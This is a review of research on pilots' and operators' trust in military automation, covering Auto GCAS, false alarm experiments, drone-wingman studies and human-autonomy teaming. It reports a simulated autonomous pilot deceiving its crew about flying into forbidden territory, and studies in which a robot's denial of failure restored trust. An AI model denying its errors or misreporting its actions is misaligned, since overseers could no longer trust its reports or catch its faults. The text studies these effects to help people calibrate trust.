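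Casey Richardson, one of the researchers on the survey, used its data to test a general model of why people adopt technology. In this model, people use a machine if they find it useful, and find it more useful if it is easy to use. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) adapted the model to Auto GCAS. The journal article that followed, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019), found a strong relationship between usefulness and use, and a medium one between ease of use and usefulness. The weaker link makes sense because Auto GCAS runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot.

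The strong link between pilots' opinion of the system and their use of it is weaker evidence about behaviour than it appears, because pilots reported both in the same survey. Answers given together tend to agree, as with McGrath's questionnaires about products. Use could also influence opinion, if pilots who fly with the system on come to see its value. Records of when pilots switched it off would be more convincing.

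In the first year of interviews for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) asked F-16 pilots how their opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it, and whether it had changed their flying. They concluded that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Healthy scepticism helped pilots form a sound view of the system, and its reliable performance, including lives saved, gave them reasons to trust it.

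Activations did not damage the system's reputation, which surprised the researchers because the developers had greatly feared nuisance recoveries. The 1.5-second limit may have worked, or pilots may have been forgiving because they knew the system could save them. The interviews also supported the test pilots' concern about the chevrons. Ho and colleagues thought the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations.

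Pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, which helped preserve their trust in the system. If the cause is a faulty sensor that technicians can replace, the pilot has good reason to keep trusting the software. But the software cannot save an aircraft if it has the wrong position, so pilots who distinguish between hardware and software should still trust the whole system less until someone fixes the fault. The claim that their trust was appropriate depends partly on whether they did so.

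The field study continued until 2018. In a 2021 briefing to the National Academies, the Air Force laboratory said the study's interviews and surveys had included about 500 F-16 pilots in total, far more than the number of participants in any of the simulator experiments on trust in drones.

### From the F-16 to the F-35

The office responsible for collision avoidance on the F-35, a newer fighter, was among the intended users of the field study. In 2015 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported plans to put Auto GCAS on the F-35 in about 2024. The work went faster, and sponsored content in Defense One, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), described it as seven years ahead of schedule. *F-35 AGCAS Testing* (Peticolas, Ascencio and colleagues, 2019) sets out the test programme, but it addresses whether the system met its requirements, not whether pilots trust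 it.

Auto GCAS already had a reputation when it reached F-35 pilots. When flight tests began at Edwards Air Force Base, Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who directed the test force, said the system had "been proven in the F-16 and the F-22", according to UK Defence Journal's *F-35 jets begin Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System tests*. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the F-22 programme had chosen a different system. Such loose comparisons can lead people to credit a new system with another's record or blame it for another's faults, much as the test pilots had confused systems with similar names. The F-35 version needs its own evidence, and a survey of its pilots would show how much F-16 experience had shaped their views.

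### The record and the stories

The first reported save, of an F-16 over Syria, made the news in February 2015. Jackman (2016) reported four confirmed saves by September 2016 in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, later put the total at ten pilots and nine F-16s in a post that Defence Blog reproduced. The extra pilot was presumably in a two-seat aircraft. The manufacturer's count is several years old, so the current total is probably higher.

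Air Combat Command describes a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The system rolled the F-16 upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off while the instructor watched from another aircraft. At first the instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had recovered the jet. In a case like this, there is little doubt that the pilot would have died without the system. It is harder to be sure of that when the pilot is conscious, because the pilot might have pulled up a moment later.

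The Air Force has publicised such stories widely. The fourth save became known through a video from the aircraft's head-up display. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country visiting the squadron that had tested the system. For the many pilots who have never experienced an activation, a colleague's account is probably the best evidence they will hear. This fits what the test pilots said about trusting other pilots over managers.

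However, stories of rescues are a poor basis for calibrating trust, because they show that the system can work but not how often it fails. The count of saves also leaves out crashes the system did not prevent and recoveries pilots did not need. The interviews show that faults occurred but do not give a failure rate.

Nine saved aircraft would be too few to confirm the design figure of 98 percent, even if the system had never failed. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, nine successes in nine attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72 percent. Roughly 150 successes in a row would be needed to support a rate of at least 98 percent. The evidence for the figure therefore comes mainly from flight tests and reconstructions of past accidents, and the saves add encouraging but limited support.

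The system also cannot help pilots whose aircraft lack it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carried it, all from the later Block 40 and 50 versions. The US Navy had not added it to its Super Hornets, and SOFREP's *A simple software upgrade might have saved this F-18 pilot's life* argues that it could have prevented a fatal crash. Such a crash is evidence for installing the system, but a pilot who hears only that a fighter hit the ground may wrongly blame Auto GCAS.

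### What the fielded studies add

The Auto GCAS research fills several gaps in the laboratory work. F-16 pilots can die if they trust the system too much or switch it off, whereas college students supervising simulated drones risk nothing by trusting wrong advice. The pilots also knew their aircraft well. Researchers could follow opinion in the squadrons for years as the system built up a record, and could see how rumours and rescues changed its reputation, which is not possible in a half-hour simulator mission.

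The research lacked experimental control because the Air Force did not randomly assign squadrons to versions of the system with and without chevrons. Pilots' opinions may have improved because the system performed well, because of publicity, or because pilots got used to it. Squadrons that used the system before and after a save might have offered a rough comparison, but news of a save spreads quickly, so an unaffected group would have been hard to find.

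The studies also relied mainly on what pilots said, and pilots have reasons to be careful when discussing safety equipment with researchers from their own service. Flight recordings could supply some of the missing evidence by showing whether pilots flew lower on comparable missions after they received Auto GCAS. Flying lower would suggest they were using it as a combat aid, while keeping to the same heights would make the fear of misuse look exaggerated.

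### From avoiding the ground to choosing a target

Auto GCAS is close to an ideal case for automatic control. Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, the ground does not move, and engineers can test the recovery thousands of times in simulation. The system acts for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. A needless recovery may spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft in close formation, but the pilot can usually resume the mission.

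Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, because they move and their pilots may react. The Air Force Research Laboratory has developed a combined air-and-ground collision avoidance system, which its *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* described as near transition to service. Pilots' experience with Auto GCAS is probably a fair guide to how they would receive that system, as long as it causes as few nuisances.

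Auto GCAS is a weaker guide to software that flies combat manoeuvres. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines tactical autopilots that manoeuvre a fighter while the pilot manages other tasks. The pilot must divide attention between the mission and the autopilot, whereas Auto GCAS needs no monitoring. Pilots also have no agreed right answer against which to judge the autopilot's tactics. They can see afterwards that a pull-up cleared a ridge, but may never know whether a different turn would have won the fight.

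Target selection is even further from what the F-16 studies tested. A machine that selects targets has to classify people and objects that may be hiding or imitating something else. As with Patriot, the operator may be unable to check its choice independently or undo a mistake. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) expect autonomous systems to be difficult to verify, and raise the possibility that robots may someday have authority to make lethal decisions. Without reliable verification, a programme could not give pilots the kind of test evidence that persuaded them to trust Auto GCAS.

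A developer of targeting software could use the same methods, by measuring which interventions operators find intrusive, involving respected users in testing, and showing crews how the system behaves before they depend on it. But F-16 pilots accepted level 7 for a brief manoeuvre that they would have made themselves if they had been conscious and aware of the danger. Their acceptance is not evidence that they would, or should, let a machine decide whom to attack.

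## What machine errors do to trust

F-16 pilots mostly kept their trust in Auto GCAS when it developed faults, but those faults were rare and unplanned, so nobody could tell how much a given error reduced trust. In the laboratory, researchers script a simulated aid to fail at chosen moments and in a chosen way, then compare people's trust and behaviour before and after the failures. A control group usually works with an aid that never fails, because trust ratings can also drift as people learn or tire.

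This control makes the experiments less realistic. A session lasts an hour or two, so a scripted aid has to fail far more often than most equipment a force would field.

### False alarms and misses

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Designers trade one error for the other by moving the alarm threshold. For example, an engine monitor that sounds at a lower temperature will miss fewer fires but raise more false alarms.

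Researchers in this field call acting on an alarm "compliance". They use "reliance" more narrowly than usual, to mean continuing with other work while the alarm is silent. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this theory for an Army contract with 32 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 48 of the 80 trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

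| | No aid | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged (of 40) | None | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (of 40) | None | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Skill at telling failures from normal readings (0 = guessing) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a true alarm (seconds) | No alarms | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

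Misses affected behaviour much as the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as quickly as those with the perfect one, and they caught 95 percent of the failures the alarm missed. This extra checking made their tracking worse than that of the group with the perfect alarm.

False alarms did more damage. Students took four times as long to respond to true alarms, and still accepted 35 percent of the false ones. Their tracking also suffered before any alarm sounded, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard it. Their average tracking error during that time was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or no alarm. The miss-prone group averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243.

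Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that students were reading the gauge early to be ready for the alarm, which is plausible because an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. The tracking result is therefore weak evidence that people who distrust the alarms also come to distrust the system when it is silent. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found a similar shift of attention towards the gauges, but that shift also fits both explanations.

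*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), an Army Research Laboratory study, found that whether false alarms or missed targets were worse depended on the person. Twenty-four students acted as a vehicle's gunner while supervising or driving a ground robot and answering spoken questions. An aid signalled the direction of hostile figures with a dot on the screen and a vibration at the waist. For half the students, it flagged all ten targets but also gave eight false alarms, while for the other half it flagged two of the ten and gave no false alarms.

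Students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention found more targets with the aid prone to misses, apparently because they searched for themselves. Those who rated themselves poor at it did better with the aid prone to false alarms, apparently because they followed every cue. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the aid. Because the 24 students were split four ways, each average comes from about six people. The result casts doubt on a universal rule, but it is too weak a basis for deciding which soldiers should get which type of alarm.

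Both experiments used aids that were right 60 percent of the time. Chen and Terrence cite a pooled analysis by Wickens and Dixon in which aids that were right less than about 70 percent of the time were worse than no aid. A force should probably reject such equipment whichever kind of error it makes. For better aids, the alarm threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Designers could overlook the harm shown by the Illinois result, that people respond more slowly to true alarms after enough false ones.

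### Early and late failures

An error in the first minutes of a mission may harm trust more than the same error later, because the operator has not yet seen the system perform well. In the F-16 simulator study, Scielzo and Lin varied the order of good and bad advice about which radar tracks were real targets. In one mission, three wrong recommendations came before two right ones, and in another, three right recommendations came before two wrong ones.

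Trust was low when all the advice was bad and in the mission that began with bad advice. It was high when all the advice was good and in the mission that began with good advice. Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission, and that trust resets when the next mission begins.

The experiment cannot establish this, because the mission that began badly contained three errors and the one that began well contained two. Some of the difference in trust may come from the number of errors rather than their order. The paper's design table and results section also give different orders of advice for two of the missions. A fair comparison would give everyone the same two errors, early for one group and late for the other, and collect ratings at the end.

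People also need enough experience with a machine to notice its errors. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 Army aviators at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. The aviators handled four simulated tasks at once in five-minute trials, and could hand any of them to automation. They used the automation about equally whether it was designed to be 70 or 90 percent reliable. If automation makes ten decisions in five minutes, it would make three errors at 70 percent reliability and one at 90 percent, a difference that a busy person could easily miss.

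The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation either, but the type of task did. Without being prompted, they handed over the management of fuel-like resources in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on. Greater use was associated with better scores, so leaving the 70 percent version on may have been sensible.

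### Incompetence and apparent bad faith

Most research on machine error concerns ability (whether the machine can do the job). People also judge one another by integrity (whether they keep their word) and benevolence (whether they look after the other person's interests). Missing a target is a failure of ability, but a drone that protects itself when it should have protected the pilot might look disloyal, regardless of its programming.

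*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes a game that the Air Force Research Laboratory used to separate these judgements. The participant plays a banker who lends real money, between $1 and $7 a round, to a runner who collects boxes in a virtual maze. The runner appears to be either a person or a humanoid robot, but its behaviour is pre-recorded. It performs well for two rounds, fails the banker in the third and fourth, and performs well again in the fifth.

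In each kind of failure the runner returns only half the loan, but for a different reason:

- **Ability:** it blunders into buildings and wanders where there are no boxes.
- **Integrity:** it collects as many boxes as before but keeps most of the money it promised to return.
- **Benevolence:** it goes after red boxes, which earn money only for itself.

The project tested 953 people online and 204 in person across several studies. In an online study with runners who appeared to be human, incompetence reduced both ratings and lending the most, and bankers responded to the broken promise and the selfishness in nearly the same way. This may be because the banker watched the incompetent runner hit buildings but could not see how much an honest or dishonest runner had earned.

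It is less clear whether failures damage trust in robots more than trust in humans. In person, participants' ratings of the robot fell further than their ratings of the human after incompetence and selfishness, but not after a broken promise. Lending fell by similar amounts regardless of the partner or the failure. In a later online study, ratings of the human fell faster. These opposite results make it premature to conclude, as Alarcon's report does, that people are biased against robots, and the in-person lending results suggest that any bias may not affect what people do.

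Pilots may apply a different standard that depends on how mature they think the machine is. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its unethical actions and might not trust it less because of them. Once they thought it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it for the same actions. The pilots were predicting their reactions to imagined machines, but their answers suggest that calling a system "experimental" could protect its reputation for a while.

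### The pull-down effect

When an operator supervises several machines, one unreliable machine can lower trust in all of them. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. The operator judges the group as a whole when they should judge each machine separately.

If three drones identify vehicles correctly 90 percent of the time and a fourth does so 50 percent of the time, their average accuracy is 80 percent. An operator who treats every drone as 80 percent reliable will rely too little on the three good ones and too much on the bad one.

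The mistake also wastes effort. Suppose four drones send 100 reports each, and the three good drones make 10 errors each while the bad one makes 50. An operator has time to check 80 reports and recognises every error in them. Checking 20 random reports from each drone would catch about 16 of the 80 errors, while checking 80 from the bad drone would catch about 40.

Judging the group as a whole is sometimes reasonable. If all four drones run the same recognition software, one drone's mistakes may be the first sign of a fault in all of them. But if the mistakes come from a cracked camera lens, the other drones are unaffected. To distinguish these cases, the operator needs to know the cause of the errors as well as the rate.

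*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an Air Force-funded experiment at George Mason University on how machine errors affect trust. Each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The student could look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70 percent of the time. Some students in each group learned the drones' accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer.

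Students who had a faulty drone and no such information trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Informed students gave the faulty drone lower trust ratings than the others, but their decisions were only slightly better. The uninformed students' similar ratings could mean that the faulty drone had lowered their trust in the other three, or that they had not worked out which drone was making the mistakes.

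### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

Joseph Lyons and four colleagues studied the question with fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*. Dolan (2024) summarised the paper for the news site PsyPost in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Thirteen current and retired pilots, with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, sat in a realistic cockpit simulator. They supervised four Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Each pilot flew six scenarios, four with one faulty drone and two with none. The pilots watched the drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target.

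The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three. Unlike Shaw's uninformed students, the pilots distinguished between the drones. They also reported a higher workload for the faulty drone than for the reliable ones.

The researchers also tried to weaken the pull-down effect by making the drones seem more distinct, giving them different kinds of names and hinting that their capabilities differed. This made no significant difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons suggested that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences. The pilots were also already judging the drones separately, so there was little pull-down effect to weaken.

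Lyons thinks the result needs replication, and one reason is the small sample of 13 people. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a sample that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a modest pull-down effect.

It is also unclear whether expertise made the difference, because the two groups had different tasks. The pilots had to spot which drone was misbehaving, which requires thinking about each drone separately, while Shaw's students had to judge labels. Students might do as well as pilots on the pilots' task, and pilots given only labels might judge the drones as a group.

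Scielzo and Lin gave pilots and novices the same drone-wingman missions. Both groups made about the same number of comments expressing distrust, although the pilots scored higher on a questionnaire about their general inclination to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). The pilots were also 17 years older on average, so their profession may not explain the difference in scores. Myers (2025), in *Fights On*, describes the Air Force laboratory's continuing research on how managing several uncrewed fighters from the cockpit affects pilots' decisions, especially when they order an attack.

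### Raising the stakes

An error matters more to an operator who has something to lose. In a second experiment, Shaw gave 30 participants $50 each and told them they would lose part of it if they scored too low in a seven-minute air-defence game. One group stood to lose $10 and the other $40. Each participant defended one zone with four drones, and an autonomous partner defended the neighbouring zone with four more. Participants could also destroy enemies in the partner's zone, and Shaw treated frequent intervention as a sign of low trust.

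The $40 group intervened more and let fewer enemies through, but did not score significantly higher. Shaw concluded that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and so create unnecessary work for themselves.

The scoring rules allow a more favourable reading of the participants' interventions. The team earned 50 points when the partner destroyed a high-value enemy in its own zone, earned 30 when the participant did it instead, and lost 30 if the enemy got through. Intervening lost the team 20 points if the partner would have succeeded and gained it 60 if the partner would have failed. If the participant's own zone didn't suffer, intervening raised the expected score whenever the partner had more than a 25 percent chance of failing. More enemies did get through in the partner's zone than in the participant's, so some of the distrust was probably deserved. The $40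 group did better by the standard of real air defence, where the aim is to stop attackers, not to collect points.

### Repairing trust

Operators who have lost trust in a machine may keep ignoring it even after technicians fix it. Researchers have therefore tested messages a machine could give people after a failure.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a delivery robot while doing a second task. Participants could send the robot off by itself or drive it by hand. The researchers compared short explanations, long explanations, an apology with a promise, and a denial. They then fitted a statistical model with hidden trust states, which they used to infer people's trust from their choices and estimate how the robot's performance and messages changed it.

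Long explanations were the most effective at restoring trust after a failure, and denial was the most effective at preventing its loss. The model's estimates of trust also matched participants' reports. The setting was civilian, and a ranking of messages is not enough to justify putting long explanations in a cockpit, where reading takes time. That decision would depend on the size of the effect and whether it lasts after another failure.

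Denial's success at restoring trust shows a problem with repair as a goal. If the robot did fail and will fail again, trust should drop, and a message that prevents this makes calibration worse. Repair experiments could test for this by fixing the fault for half the participants and leaving it in place for the rest. A good message would restore reliance only among participants whose robot was fixed.

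The Air Force pilots who discussed unethical machines would want to understand how such a machine had processed the situation before trusting it again, but they doubted their ability to understand it. An explanation they cannot follow might still reassure them, and denial carries the same danger.

That danger is greater with aids built on language models, which none of these experiments tested. These models can produce a long, fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. If people respond to an explanation's length and fluency rather than its accuracy, the most effective form of repair in the delivery experiment would also be the easiest way to restore trust when it isn't warranted. An experiment on these aids would need to include false explanations and measure whether people go back to relying on the aid after hearing them.

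## Machines as team members

In a team, people and machines depend on each other's information and actions, whereas someone who checks a drone's labels needs only the labels, and the drone needs nothing back. The National Academies, whose study of human-AI teaming the Air Force laboratory sponsored, therefore do not count a soldier's rifle, helmet or map as a teammate, however much the soldier relies on it. Software that flies a drone for a crew might be one, because it cannot fly the right route until someone gives it the next target, and the crew cannot photograph the target until the drone reaches the right height.

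Communication in a team has to go both ways. Researchers say that team members "push" information when they send it unasked and "pull" it when they ask for it. Pulling takes longer, and people can only ask for information they know they lack. A navigator who tells the pilot about a speed limit before the drone reaches it saves the pilot from having to ask, and may prevent a mistake the pilot would not have anticipated.

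Team members also need compatible plans, so that each can predict what the others will do. Most research on teams assumes that everyone has the same goal. A National Academies committee questions this assumption for large military operations, where headquarters might want a drone to stay over a town while the squad below wants it moved. If software acts on information the squad doesn't have, the squad might distrust it even when it is working well. The committee therefore recommends research on "directability", the ability of people and machines to influence each other's behaviour, alongside research on transparency.

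### A simulated drone crew

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated control station for a reconnaissance drone, which Nancy Cooke and her colleagues in Arizona have used since the late 1990s. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the original laboratory, and the Office of Naval Research paid for an upgrade in 2010. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the three roles. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and height limits at each target, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. They communicate by typed messages. A mission has 11 or 12 targets and lasts up to 40 minutes.

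At each target, the navigator should first send the pilot the information. The pilot and photographer then negotiate a speed and height, and the photographer finally confirms that the picture is good. The researchers express the timing as a ratio:

coordination score = time from information to confirmation ÷ time from negotiation to confirmation

If the navigator's information arrives 90 seconds before the confirmation and the negotiation takes place 30 seconds before it, the score is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. If the information arrives only 20 seconds before the confirmation, the score falls to 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means the pilot and photographer agreed on settings before they knew the limits.

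The Air Force laboratory built a synthetic pilot for this crew. It used ACT-R, a programming framework that imitates human memory, perception and learning, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still struggled with the many ways people phrase things, so the researchers gave its human partners message templates. A navigator would type one short sentence for the name of the next waypoint, another for its type, and others for the limits on speed and altitude.

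In other experiments, a researcher in another room plays the machine pilot, typing with a similarly restricted vocabulary. This Wizard-of-Oz method lets experimenters choose when the machine fails and avoids software crashes. But it tests how people respond to a machine the researchers have imagined, which may differ from one that can be built.

### Novice, synthetic and expert pilots

The Office of Naval Research funded the main comparison, which involved 30 teams. Ten had a novice human pilot, ten had the synthetic pilot, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for exchanging information at the right times. Students from Arizona State University filled the other roles. Each team flew five missions in a seven-hour session.

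| | Novice pilot | Synthetic pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score (out of 1,000) | 249 | 293 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 765 | 608 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 866 | 820 | 939 |
| Teamwork, as rated by experimenters (1 to 5) | 2.26 | 2.25 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 19.3 | 14.9 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

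McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, concluded that synthetic teams performed as well as all-human teams at the mission level but processed targets less efficiently. "As well as" somewhat overstates the finding, which was that the difference was not statistically significant. With ten teams in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. The synthetic pilot could have been noticeably better or worse for a team than a novice without the experiment showing it.

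The synthetic pilot also stopped responding in four of its 50 missions, and the researchers replaced the missing team scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying teamwork, but in real operations a pilot that stops responding has failed. Scoring those four missions as zero would lower the synthetic teams' average to about 270, still no worse than the novices' 249.

Before the experiment, the synthetic pilot had averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple software partners, better than the human novices. With human partners, it averaged 608. These scores varied about three times as much as those of the novice pilots, so a few very bad missions may account for part of the drop. But the comparison suggests that the software could fly the drone well enough and that its problems arose mainly in working with people.

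The National Academies attribute the problem to the synthetic pilot's failure to anticipate what its teammates would need. The pilot could communicate in restricted language, but its teammates had to ask for what they needed, which delayed the photographs. More surprisingly, the human teammates began to behave like the synthetic pilot, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

Message counts support only part of this account. Expert-led teams sent the most status updates and synthetic teams the fewest, which is consistent with the idea that pushing information helps. Cooke and colleagues also concluded that synthetic teams pulled more information than they pushed. Yet these teams made the fewest inquiries about one another's status, between five and six in both the first and last missions. Over the same period, inquiries fell from 14 to 7 in the novice teams and from 18 to 13 in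 the expert-led teams. The expert-led teams, which performed best, therefore sent more updates and asked more questions than the others, as expected given that the expert's script included questions. The synthetic teams stood out for repeating requests and for failing to develop a routine that made questions unnecessary.

The expert pilots also flew better, so the researchers cannot attribute their teams' success to communication alone. To separate the two effects, they would have to give one group an expert's flying and another group an expert's messages.

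The odds of dealing with an unexpected event, such as the sudden appearance of a new target, were also about four times as high for expert-led teams as for novice teams. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* attributes this to flexibility. Expert-led teams reorganised their messages, their use of the controls and the drone's flight as conditions changed. Novice teams changed their use of the controls and the flight but changed their messages less, while synthetic teams changed all three less.

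### Training people to work with a machine

If an expert pilot can improve a crew's habits, training before a mission might do the same. Researchers tested this with 30 teams of three, according to a summary in the US National Science Foundation's public repository. A researcher played the autonomous member of each team. The foundation presumably helped fund the work, since the repository holds research it has supported.

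One group of teams received coordination training, in which one member introduced timely exchanges of information so that the others would pick up the timing. Another received trust-calibration training, which emphasised the machine's shortcomings. A control group received neither. During the missions, the experimenters introduced automation failures and autonomy failures. In a related experiment on the same simulator, an automation failure meant a fault in the displays that the pilot and photographer shared, and an autonomy failure meant that the synthetic pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed.

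Teams with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures. They also had higher anticipation ratios, which compare information sent with information requested. Teams with trust-calibration training reported steadier trust in the machine but performed no better than the control group.

This result is a reason not to treat trust as the goal of training. People who expect a machine to fail may be less upset when it does, but still not know what to do. Coordination training taught them to respond by sending the right information at the right time. However, the result comes from about ten teams in each condition, and the "machine" was a cooperative researcher whose failures were planned. It might be harder to train people for software that fails in ways its designers did not foresee.

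*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, a study funded by the National Science Foundation, used the same kind of crew and found that requests for information were particularly important during failures. The best teams also matched their communication to the complexity of the failure. The importance of requests makes sense, because a navigator can send routine information out of habit but must ask to learn what a malfunctioning pilot has missed. A crew that learned only to minimize questions could therefore do badly during failures.

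### Trust over repeated missions

The Navy-funded study *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) had 22 teams fly ten missions over two sessions, a week or two apart, with a hidden researcher playing the autonomous pilot. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 out of 5 between sessions. The teams that performed worst also tended to report less trust, both in the pilot and between their two human members.

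The fall in trust is only weak evidence that failures erode it, since no team worked with a flawless pilot for comparison. The fall was also of borderline statistical significance, and the paper contradicts itself on the direction of its answer scale. The link between trust and performance does not show whether low trust harms a team's work or poor work lowers trust.

The last mission included a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew the drone into enemy territory while denying that it was going there. Only 41 percent of the teams caught this in time, although the researchers had pointed out the forbidden waypoint to navigators during training. The attack came at the end of a long day, and fatigue may explain some of the failures. Still, a crew that relies on a teammate's messages to learn where the drone is going can be misled if those messages are false, so an independent display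 of the drone's position is more useful than better communication with the teammate.

*Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, also funded by the National Science Foundation, studied 22 teams that used robotic combat vehicles in a mission built in the video game Minecraft. Trust in the vehicles fell when breakdowns delayed the mission and rose again afterwards, while trust in the human partner, the superior and the team stayed high. Participants' trust in the team was evidently not an average of their trust in its members, so researchers who ask only about the team could miss serious doubts about the machine.

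### The Army laboratory's STRONG programme and the language barrier

The Army laboratory's programme Strengthening Teamwork for Robust Operations in Novel Groups (STRONG) brought university researchers together with laboratory staff to work on these problems and develop the science of teams that mix people and intelligent software. Novel groups matter because soldiers may have to work with unfamiliar people and machines at short notice, without the long practice that lets crew members anticipate one another.

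A National Academies panel reviewed the laboratory's human research in May 2019. In its report, *2019-2020 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2020), the panel praised STRONG as an innovative way to fill gaps in the laboratory's expertise, especially on teams of humans. It was less sure how the laboratory would measure the programme's success or produce more than incremental results. It also thought much of the laboratory's research on human-autonomy teaming repeated earlier work in new terms, and it wanted fewer experiments on ordinary college students.

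The laboratory's own scientists were also cautious. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a report separate from STRONG, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) called the team an "imperfect metaphor" for people working with software. They concluded that agents would not communicate like human teammates in complex missions without progress in language processing, explainable AI and human science. Agents lacked a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to others, which people use to guess what a colleague needs without being asked.

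Barnes and colleagues gave the example of a robot told to put a glass of water down. A person would look for a table, but a robot that processed only the words might drop the glass or leave it on the floor. Researchers had tried to prevent such misunderstandings with Controlled English, a restricted form of the language for particular subjects such as military intelligence. It worked in the laboratory, but Barnes and colleagues doubted that it would work in unforeseen situations.

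Language models have since removed much of this barrier. They can follow ordinary, misspelled and incomplete sentences, keep track of a conversation, infer that the glass belongs on a table, and ask when an instruction is unclear. A crew working with a modern model would not need the synthetic pilot's templates. The 2019 conclusion is now mainly useful for understanding why the earlier experiments were so restricted.

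A fluent language model may still fail to send the right message at the right moment. For example, it could answer every question from the photographer but not mention a height limit until someone asked. There is reason to be hopeful, because the expert pilot in the drone experiment followed a script, and a designer could give a language model much the same instructions. None of the experiments described here tried this. Testing a model as the pilot, with and without the script, would show how much of the expert's advantage software can now reproduce.

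Ordinary language may also be unsuitable for some teams. The National Academies note that aircrews use short codes to avoid ambiguity, and that people and working dogs cooperate through signals and behaviour. A model that writes several sentences when a pilot expects two words would be a poor teammate in a busy cockpit.

### Tool or teammate?

According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the argument over whether to call a machine a teammate dates to the 1960s, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart wanted them to extend what people could do. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who sides with Engelbart, prefers terms such as "supertool" and "active appliance".

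According to the National Academies, Shneiderman thinks that calling a machine a "teammate" leads users to expect more than designers can deliver, and may mislead and disappoint them. A tool, by contrast, clearly serves someone's goals and is under someone's control. Critics also worry that people will credit a teammate with judgement it does not have, and that responsibility will become unclear when something goes wrong. For example, if a drone strays into forbidden airspace, a crew that thinks of its software as "the pilot" may blame the software, while a crew that thinks of it as an autopilot is more likely to ask who was supposed to be watching.

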